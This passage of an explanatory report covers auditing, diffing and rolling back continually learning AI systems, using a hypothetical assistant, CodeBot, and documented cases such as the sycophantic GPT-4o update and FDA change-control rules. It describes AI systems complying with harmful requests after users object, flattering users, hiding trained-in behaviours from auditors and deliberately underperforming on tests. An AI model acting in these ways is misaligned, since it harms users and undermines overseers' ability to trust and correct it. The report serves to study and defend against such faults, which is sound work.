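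CodeBot has written 212 notes since 3 May. Its log lists the notes it retrieved for each answer, and the same note appears in 22 of the 24 failures. According to that note, people at this company who object to a refusal belong to the security team, and CodeBot should apologise and carry on. The note's record links it to a session on 9 May, when a security engineer complained about a refusal during an authorised penetration test. CodeBot had generalised a true statement about that engineer to everyone at the company who objects to a refusal.

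The note may not have caused the failures. CodeBot might retrieve it after every objection, in which case it would appear in the failures anyway. To check, the auditors delete it from a copy of CodeBot and repeat the test, and the copy fulfils two requests. When they instead delete a different, equally common note, the copy fulfils 23. This is good evidence that the first note caused most of the failures. Removing it from the live system and dealing with anything it has already influenced is a separate job.

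### The records an audit needs

The auditors could not have made any of these comparisons if nobody had saved the 3 May version. The table lists the main records.

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Version identifier, with saved weights, notes, tools and settings | Rerunning exactly the two versions in question |
| Every memory edit, with its date, source session and the text before and after | Tracing a note to the experience behind it |
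| Notes retrieved for each answer | Narrowing down the suspects |
| Source data for each weight update, in order, with the random seed | Repeating the update without the suspect examples |
| Reward settings and every change to them | Separating what users taught the system from what a new reward taught it |
| Test prompts, answers, scores and grader version | Reproducing a result, or regrading it |
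| Rejected updates, with reasons | Finding mistakes in the gate itself |

Khan and colleagues save every version and keep a ledger of the reason for each update, the failures that prompted it and its test scores. The ledger proved useful when their gate wrongly rejected an update. A platform error had deleted one test result, so the gate compared one failure in 89 results with one in 90 and treated the difference as a rise in the failure rate. They corrected the comparison and tested the update again, and the ledger records both decisions.

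Barez suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learns in deployment. He expects continual learning to make it harder to tell whether harm came from the original training, later learning or both. Saved versions of the model make the source much easier to identify, because auditors can combine old and new parts, as they did with CodeBot.

### What reading the notes can show

If a system stores what it learns as text, ordinary software can compare two versions of its memory files and list every addition, deletion and change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that text also helps when an attacker feeds the system harmful material one piece at a time, so that a filter on incoming data detects nothing suspicious. A filter can then examine the text the system kept.

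Volume is the most obvious limit. An assistant that writes three 50-word notes in each of 1,000 sessions accumulates 150,000 words, which would take one person about ten hours to read. Comparing two recent snapshots leaves less to read, and another language model can sort the notes, but neither helps much if the harmful notes look ordinary. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the notes that weakened refusals only described how to complete harmless tasks.

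Two notes that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. For instance, one note might record that a configuration file contains the administrator's password, and another that CodeBot should post the configuration file to a public support forum when an installation fails. With 212 new notes there are 22,366 pairs, and testing each pair with 300 prompts would require about 6.7 million answers.

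Searching by halves takes much less work. The auditors load half of the new notes into the old version, keep whichever half recreates the failures, and divide it again. This finds a single harmful note among 212 in at most eight rounds, but it can miss a harmful pair when the two notes fall into different halves. Taking notes away from the new version works better for a pair, because removing either note stops the failures. But if two notes can each cause the failures alone, removing only one won't stop them. Auditors who don't know which case they face should try both adding and removing notes.

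Text can also seem to be the main cause of a change when it is not. Khan and colleagues' harness gained clauses telling the model not to refuse certain kinds of request. With the first evolved version, GPT-5.3-Codex fulfilled 10.7% of harmful requests, up from 1.3% without the harness, and they concluded that such clauses act as permissions. But when they removed or reworded similar clauses in a later version, the unsafe rate did not change measurably, while all four models they tested refused harmless tool tasks more often, by 4 to 28 percentage points. The original rise was not statistically significant, and they ran each condition only once in the later tests, so the clauses may still have some effect, but reading them could not have shown whether they did.

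### Comparing two models from the inside

To find out what changed in a model's weights, researchers look for systematic differences between two versions, a method called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this to version control software, which shows programmers which lines of code have changed, and suggests that the method might have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release.

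Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the difference between the two models. Averaging cancels much of what varies from text to text and leaves what the training added to all of them. They translated this average difference into words the model associates with it. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote also pushed its answers towards the subject of its training. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, for example, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke.

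An automated investigator built on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 30 of 33 models (91%). An investigator without the internal results did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Naming the general topic was often enough to count as a success. When specific details were required, the success rates were 30% with the internal results and 1% without them.

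These changes were artificially narrow. Most of the models had trained on thousands of examples about one subject, and Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting to that subject. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace. When the team mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the investigators' average score fell below even the lower standard. A coding assistant that learns from a day's varied work is probably closer to the mixed case, so auditors shouldn't expect a 91% success rate on its updates.

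Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data by comparing only the models' output scores. At 30 positions in each of about 1,000 ordinary texts, they subtract the old model's score for each possible next token from the new model's and list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They then count which tokens are listed most often. This picked out more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture they tried, including two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

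Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to hide them. The resulting tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that AI graders favour recipes containing chocolate. But they could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. Without the list, an auditor who saw "chocolate" would have a useful clue but would still have to find out what the model does with chocolate. The choice of text also matters. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers emerged only with Spanish or multilingual text.

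Auditors who can see only answers may miss such a change. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had a language model describe how the answers differed. They found undocumented changes, including a rise in the share of answers containing tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. Their methods failed on another model, which researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to those prompts.

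### How often automated auditors succeed

The largest of these tests, *AuditBench*, had less encouraging results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) altered Llama 3.3 70B to produce 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit them. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

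The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many openings for the altered model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only text.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in concealment. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. The investigator also used its tools poorly. It never tried the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

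The hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may make them easier to find than faults that emerge gradually. Two other features of the test made them harder to find. None of the tools compared the altered model with the original, whereas auditors of an updated system may have the release baseline. The altered models were also trained to hide their behaviours, which most ordinary drift doesn't involve. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for real updates, but they do show that an auditor's failure to find anything is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

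Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues describe another in which a team had to identify models that deliberately did badly on certain tests and classified only one of five correctly.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

An auditor may know that a model's weights changed but not which experience changed them. Data attribution ranks training examples by their likely contribution to a behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that existing attribution methods do not work well on modern language models because these models have so many weights.

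In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) carried out nearly the whole audit sequence on a fault that nobody had planted. They compared checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights, from before and after a stage of training on 378,341 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Afterward, the model sometimes fulfilled harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It still refused the same requests without the added instruction, so a standard safety test would probably have missed the problem.

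To trace the cause, they fed the harmful and harmless answers to the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations for one from those for the other. The result, v, is a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They calculated a similar direction, d, for each training pair by subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

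score = (v · d) / (|v| |d|)

A score near 1 means the pair pushed the model towards the harmful behaviour. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as preferred and a refusal as rejected.

The researchers then removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeated the training stage. On test prompts of the risky kind, harmful answers fell from 7.63% to 2.86%, compared with 6.67% after removing 30,000 random pairs. Reversing the labels of the suspect pairs instead of removing them lowered the rate to 1.66%, but also somewhat reduced mathematical ability. These results are strong evidence that the suspect pairs contributed to the harmful answers, though more than a third of those answers remained after the pairs were removed.

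A simpler method, which used a language model to rate how toxic the two answers in each pair were, did almost as well. Removing just the 3,000 pairs rated most toxic cut harmful answers to 3.48%. The activation method did better when removing more pairs, and it cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the ratings. Toxicity ratings also work only when auditors already know that toxic answers are the problem, whereas comparing the checkpoints can reveal a problem they didn't expect.

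The study covers one behaviour in one family of models. A product that updates every five hours would make part of the search easier. If a fault appeared in one of 144 saved versions and persisted in later ones, auditors could find the first faulty version in at most eight tests by repeatedly testing the middle version of the remaining range, and then search only the data from that update.

The removal test would be harder. If the fault began at update 20, auditors would have to repeat that update without the suspect data and then rerun the 124 later ones to see what today's model would have been like. The result would still be approximate because, as with replayed conversations, the later data come from users responding to a different version of the model than the one being rerun.

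### Checking the mechanism behind refusals

Barez proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals survive each update. He argues that inspecting, say, 50 known features would take less work than sampling large numbers of prompts, that the check could run after every batch of updates, and that it might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. He accepts that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

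Researchers can find something like such a mechanism in a fixed model. They run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get what is often called the refusal direction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that removing this direction from the activations at every layer reduced refusal of harmful requests from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Refusals in the models tested therefore depended heavily on this direction.

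It is less useful for judging later versions. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In one condition, they added examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones to the training data. In another, they used the same examples to keep the model's output scores close to the original's.

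On Mistral, training on the example answers lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for preserving the output scores. But training on the answers also moved the refusal direction further from where it started. An auditor who checked only the direction would have judged that model to be the more damaged one, even though it fulfilled far fewer harmful requests. On Llama, most refusals after this training survived even when the experimenters removed the refusal direction they had extracted from the updated model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the direction is "not a reliable proxy for behavioral safety".

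The direction still had some use as a signal. The same training raised Mistral's refusal rate by 53.4 percentage points on a set of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones. A change that large would have justified an alarm, but the auditor couldn't have told from the alarm whether the model had become too permissive or too cautious.

Other work suggests why checking a fixed list of components would fail. *SafeEvo* (2026) finds that several overlapping circuits, or groups of connected components, can each support refusal, and that the components in them gradually change during safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes refusal as a multidimensional structure that fine-tuning can move and distort. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to suppress refusals, then trained it on general instruction-and-answer examples, roughly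 0.1% of which were refusals. Much of the refusal behaviour returned, although the training had not reversed the edit. A model may therefore still refuse by another route when a component is missing, and finding the component intact doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses.

The check could still be a useful extra warning because it takes little work. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted each direction from 224 prompts, and the method needs only activations, so nobody has to generate or grade answers. If the direction moves sharply, the developer can run a full set of refusal tests, but should still run the usual tests if it doesn't. Barez hopes the check can give early warning, which remains unproven. Early warning matters most, because a check that detects a change only after behaviour has changed adds little to testing the behaviour itself.

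### What outside auditors would need

Someone with ordinary access to a product can compare its answers over time, as Kempf and colleagues did, if the old version is still available or someone saved its answers. Kempf and colleagues say their methods are not yet reliable enough to serve as a safety audit on their own. Kocher and colleagues' method requires both versions' scores for all possible tokens, far more than most commercial APIs return. Comparing activations requires both sets of weights, or software that runs the auditors' calculations on the developer's machines.

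The removal test for weights requires the training data, the earlier checkpoint and enough computing power to repeat the training. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open models whose developers release all the necessary material. Auditing private memory requires the notes, their edit history and the retrieval logs, as well as permission from the customer whose information they contain.

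Barez argues that auditors of a continually learning system need continuous access to its training data, its updates and its current weights. Developers may refuse to hand over weights or customers' conversations, but they could run auditors' tests internally and share only the results. Auditors would then need some assurance that the company had tested the right version. When releasing each checkpoint, the developer could publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Auditors could use the code to confirm that a saved copy is unaltered, then compare that copy's answers with the public product's to check that customers were using the same model.

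## Rolling back a bad update

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. A developer can roll back before anyone has traced the cause of a fault, and this works well if the developer notices the fault quickly and has kept a good copy of the system. Rollback becomes harder once later learning has built on the fault, and it can't reverse what users and agents have already done.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

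The best-documented case is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits giving too much weight to short-term feedback while adjusting the model's default personality. It published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes, which it tests separately and then combines. This one included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The updated model also fuelled users' anger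 and encouraged impulsive decisions. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No release test measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poor evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that training had used as a reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it.

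OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying subscribers.

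Memories that ChatGPT saved while the update was live may have remained after the rollback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April announced a change to when GPT-4o saved memories. OpenAI has seen cases where a user's memory made the model's flattery worse, though it has no evidence of a general effect. Both accounts describe restoring the model, but neither mentions checking the saved memories.

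OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The company also began adding tests for flattery, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The new tests would probably have caught the April update. But the next fault may be one that nobody has written a test for, so the greater weight on testers' impressions could matter more.

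### Later reversals

Companies have reversed several changes since then. The table combines entries from the release notes with three cases from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which is about the company's coding agent.

| Change | Time before reversal or repair | What revealed the fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 days | User feedback and internal signals | Previous model |
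| o4-mini update meant to improve answer length, June 2025 | Under a week | Automated monitoring of content flags | Rollback of the update |
| GPT-5.2 given less thinking time by mistake, January 2026 | 25 days | Not stated | Previous setting |
| Claude Code's default effort lowered, March 2026 | 34 days | User complaints | Previous setting |
| Claude Code bug that erased earlier reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | User complaints | Corrected code |
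| Claude Code instruction to write less, April 2026 | 4 days | A broader set of tests | Previous instructions |

Restoring old weights would not have fixed any of the last four. The three Claude Code faults affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce them at first. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

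### Carrying out a rollback

The developer should first stop the system from learning. Otherwise each new update builds on the fault, and an agent that writes notes keeps adding to them. The developer should also stop instances from sharing what they learn and save a copy of the faulty version for the audit. A temporary fix to the system prompt can protect users until the rollback is complete, as OpenAI's did, but the developer should then remove it, because the old model was never tested with those instructions.

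The next task is to find the last good version. If the fault appeared suddenly, a binary search through the saved versions will find the first bad one. If it grew gradually, there may be no clear first bad version, and the safest choice is the latest version that still passes a strict comparison with the release baseline.

The developer must also be able to run that version. Customers who use a closed model depend on their provider for this, and can't go back to the model once the provider withdraws it. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, although some users considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

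A rollback should restore the weights, memory, tools and settings to the same point in time. In the CodeBot audit, restoring everything except the notes would have left the fault almost unchanged. The monitors also have to match the restored model, since an activation probe fitted to the later weights may not work on the earlier ones.

The developer then retests the restored system, starting with the prompts that exposed the fault. The developer can run the full update gate after the old version is back in service, because running it first would leave users with a version known to be harmful. Once the restored system has passed, the developer can decide whether any of the discarded learning is worth recovering.

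### Fourteen checkpoints later

Suppose CodeBot has one set of weights for all its users and updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did. At checkpoint 100 it learns to give in when a user objects to a refusal. The developers notice 72 hours later, about as long as OpenAI took to recognise the GPT-4o problem. By then CodeBot has reached checkpoint 114, and the last 14 checkpoints have all built on the faulty one, so the last good checkpoint is 99.

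| | Discard | Replay | Correct forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Checkpoint 99 | Checkpoint 99 | Checkpoint 114 |
| Users are protected | Once checkpoint 99 is back | Once checkpoint 99 is back | Once a corrected version passes the gate |
| Learning lost | All 15 updates | Whatever came from the removed data | Ideally none |
| Main risk | The same reward teaches the fault again | The remaining data still contain the fault | The habit survives unnoticed |

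Discarding the 15 updates is simple and probably loses little. Live training raised Composer's lasting edits by only about 2% in Cursor's A/B test, so few users would miss three days of it. But if the reward still favours compliance, CodeBot will learn the same behaviour again, so the developers have to correct the reward before they restart learning.

Replay means starting from checkpoint 99 and repeating the later updates without the harmful data. If each update takes two hours to repeat from saved records, the 15 updates take 30 hours. Users can work with checkpoint 99 in the meantime. Only the final version needs to pass the full gate, because users never receive the others.

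Deciding which data to remove is the difficult part. After checkpoint 100, CodeBot gave in more often, users rated it highly for doing so, and those ratings went into the next 14 updates. If each batch contains 1,000 such conversations, removing them from the first batch leaves 14,000 in the later ones. Even when cleaned thoroughly, the data come from conversations with other checkpoints, the kind of mismatch that Jackson and colleagues try to avoid. Replay is therefore worthwhile mainly when the lost updates contained something valuable that new data would be slow to replace.

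In forward correction, the developers keep checkpoint 114 and train the fault out of it. Cursor dealt with both of Composer's reward exploits by changing the reward, which is the right repair when the reward caused the fault. But users keep using the faulty version until the correction works, unless the developers restore an older one.

A fault can escape such a correction, as OpenAI found when ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward meant for its "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had never been released with the Nerdy personality, but according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came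 from*, it had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing it in the coding tool Codex.

Correcting one behavior can also make others worse. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score fell from 27.2 to 22.8 on a set of difficult health questions and from 51.7 to 48.7 on mental-health situations. Because the update changed both length and tone, these results don't show which change made the model worse.

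CodeBot's developers should restore checkpoint 99 immediately, correct the reward and resume learning from new data. They can attempt a replay later if the rollback turns out to have lost something useful from those three days.

### Why deleting a note may not be enough

Anyone with access can easily delete a harmful note from stored memory, but deleting it doesn't undo any effects it has already had. The note from which CodeBot learned to give in to objections had existed for eight days before the check that led auditors to it, and it could have influenced much else in that time.

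Suppose CodeBot retrieved the note in 40 sessions and wrote 31 new notes during them. Five of these repeat the lesson in other words, perhaps as a summary of how to work with the company's engineers. Deleting the original note leaves all five in place, and a search for its wording may find none of them. If the log records which notes CodeBot had retrieved when it wrote each new one, the developers can find all 31, set them aside, and restore only those that pass a test.

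The lesson may also have reached other instances through a shared library of notes. If so, the developers have to delete every copy and keep a list of deleted entries, so that an instance that has been offline doesn't upload the note again. They also have to change the rule CodeBot uses to draw such conclusions, or the next complaint from a security engineer may produce the same note.

Deleting the note helps least if the developer has trained a model on sessions that the note influenced, because the lesson is then in the weights too. In OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, later training can similarly spread a rewarded habit, especially when that training reuses the model's own outputs.

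### Whether unlearning removes anything

When an update has trained harmful knowledge or behaviour into the weights and no clean checkpoint exists, the developer can try unlearning, which changes the weights to remove that knowledge or behaviour without retraining from scratch. It is hard to confirm that unlearning worked, because a model that has lost a fact can give the same answers as one that has only stopped stating it.

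Bakman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues in which language models regained supposedly unlearned knowledge after further fine-tuning on data that were related to the removed material but did not repeat it. This suggests that unlearning had left much of the knowledge in place, although the related data may also have helped the models infer some of it.

Bakman and colleagues' experiment avoids that difficulty because facts about fictional authors returned after one harmless training step on data unrelated to those authors. But the researchers had deliberately built the models to withhold the facts and then reveal them, so the result shows that a model can retain knowledge that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal. Hu and colleagues' study is better evidence about what happens after a real attempt to remove knowledge.

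Testers can help separate hidden knowledge from new learning by giving the same further training to the unlearned model and to a similar model that never learned the facts. If the unlearned model then answers 70% of questions about the facts and the other only 15%, most of the recovered knowledge was probably still there after unlearning. A developer who already has a model that never learned the facts would do better to release that one, so the comparison is most useful in advance, for testing an unlearning method on facts the developer has planted in a trial model.

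A system that keeps learning is routinely fine-tuned further, so a test taken immediately after unlearning may be out of date within a few updates. The developer should therefore keep tests for the removed knowledge in the regression set and run them at every gate. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to assume that unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge and that later training may bring it back.

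### Designs that make reversal easier

A developer can keep new learning separate from the original weights by storing it in a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. The system then uses W + BA, and removing the adapter restores W exactly.

Removing an adapter is less simple when several build on one another. Suppose a correct output is 10 and the original weights give 0. The first adapter raises the output to 6, and the second, trained on top of it, adds the remaining 4. If the developer removes the first because it is harmful, the output is 4, whereas a second adapter trained without the first might have reached 10. The developer can cleanly remove the newest adapter, but removing an older one means retraining those that came after it.

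Versioned memory also lets the developer restore any earlier state, because the system never overwrites a note. It has a similar limit, though, because later notes may depend on the one the developer wants to remove.

Enmo Safety, the self-updating safety harness of Khan and colleagues, saves earlier versions and limits the size of each change. Every update must be one of seven operations, such as adding a search pattern or a clause to the prompt. A pattern can have at most 160 characters and a new piece of text at most 500, and the software rejects phrases such as "always comply". If an update fails the gate, the software restores the previous files byte for byte.

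In the first series of tests, the limits stopped five of 11 proposed updates and the gate stopped another four, two of which would have increased harmful behaviour. One version of the harness reduced unsafe answers on the two weakest of six models, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, but made no clear difference to the other four. These were the only two significant results in 18 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

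Khan and colleagues did not separately test a rollback after several later updates, which is the harder case. One accepted clause in their study shows why this case matters. It contained a statement that the harness had detected no sign of harm and an instruction to complete the task. When the experimenters disguised harmful requests by replacing letters with digits, the harness failed to detect them and added the clause. The share of harmful tasks completed rose from 0% without the harness to 16% with it on Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 12% to 28% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash. Each rate comes from only 25 tasks.

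They fixed this in a new version, v22, by rewording the clause. The change reduced the rates to 0% and 8% but made the models refuse more harmless tasks, and v22 did not go through the gate for each model. Khan and colleagues note that one command can restore the previous version, v21. That would help little with this fault, because v21 still contains the original clause.

### What rollback leaves behind

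Rolling back a system doesn't remove what it has already produced. A criminal who received malware from checkpoint 107 still has it, and insecure code that a customer accepted may already be running in a product. The developers can use their logs to find affected customers and warn them.

Agents can do harm that is harder to reverse. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety and security, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) include rollback hooks among an agent's safeguards, but warn that an attack on an agent with tools can cause irreversible actions in the real world. A company can reclaim a mistaken refund, though it may lose some goodwill, but it can't make outsiders forget a confidential file. Prevention matters more for such harm. In September 2025, OpenAI revised its guidelines for model behaviour to say that agents should prefer reversible approaches, minimise irreversible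 actions and disclose them.

Rollback can also remove things users value. Restoring CodeBot's memory to 3 May would delete all 212 notes written since then, most of them harmless and some useful. Removing only the harmful note and those derived from it would preserve more, but it takes longer and may miss some of the derived notes. The developer can restore the old state first and then add the other notes back in tested batches.

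For some users, what a rollback removes is a personal loss. Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak* describes a study of 54,861 online posts about two abrupt changes, the 2023 restrictions on erotic role-play in the companion app Replika and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose by 24.7 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT, and many users wanted the earlier version back. Both changes introduced new versions, but a rollback can be just as abrupt for someone used to the version it removes. TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* reports that complaint from a ChatGPT user about another product change. Developers should therefore tell users what a rollback will remove and let them export their harmless preferences first.

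A developer can't roll back a model that customers run on their own equipment. OpenAI released two models of this kind in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which customers can also customise. If such a model has a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version and explain the danger, but can't make anyone install it. A customer who has fine-tuned the faulty version would also have to repeat that training on the corrected one.

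## What regulators and developers require when an approved system changes

Most rules require a new assessment of a changed AI system only under specific conditions, such as a new purpose, an unplanned change or a large amount of extra training. A system that keeps learning can change its behaviour considerably without meeting any of these conditions. Medical regulators have worked on this problem the longest, and their rules are the most detailed.

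### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA asked when this requirement should apply to devices that learn continuously. The AI devices it had authorised by then were typically locked, meaning they did not learn in use. In December 2022, Congress addressed the question in a law that allows predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes future changes in its application, FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

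FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

The December 2024 text illustrates them with invented products. One is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The list of modifications has to be short and specific. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same change or each hospital will get its own.

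The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark beforehand. In the alarm example, false alarms must fall significantly, while the share of unstable patients detected must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. FDA wants each new version compared with both the original and the last modified version, which guards against small losses that add up across updates. If an update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and drops the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, so it can't keep retesting a bad update until it passes.

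In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, explains how one might affect another, and describes the cumulative effect of making them all.

The law also limits which version of an older device a new one can be compared with. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan for changes, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. A modified version can be used for the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

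### What falls outside the plan

The FDA's guidance on AI for medical devices includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer first checks whether the plan lists the change, then whether it followed the plan's methods and met its targets. If both are true, it documents the change and goes ahead. Otherwise it applies the ordinary rules, which will usually require a new application.

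FDA's examples show how narrow a plan can be:

| Invented device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms after retraining | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use with more smartphones that meet a camera standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for a group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

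During retraining, the alarm unexpectedly gained the ability to predict instability. Under the plan, the manufacturer could not advertise this ability, even though the model performed as well as before at its original task. A rule like this would be hard to follow for developers of a general-purpose assistant, which keeps acquiring uses that nobody listed.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can ask for seizure or an injunction. In June, FDA (2026) created a device class for radiological software that measures features in images and has a change control plan. The binding rules for that class, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), require the label to say that the device has a plan and to describe the modifications already made, including current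 performance.

### What authorised devices do in practice

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its model is locked, and the manufacturer updated it in one discrete step under a plan FDA had authorised beforehand. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

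FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves. The agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates, acknowledges that such plans are more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the updates may change. However, *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. So a legal route for learning in use exists, but authorised devices normally change in discrete, controlled steps.

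Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had one. The study describes this as a missed opportunity, but plans are optional and FDA authorised the first only in the third quarter of 2023. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stresses that manufacturers can still apply separately for each significant change.

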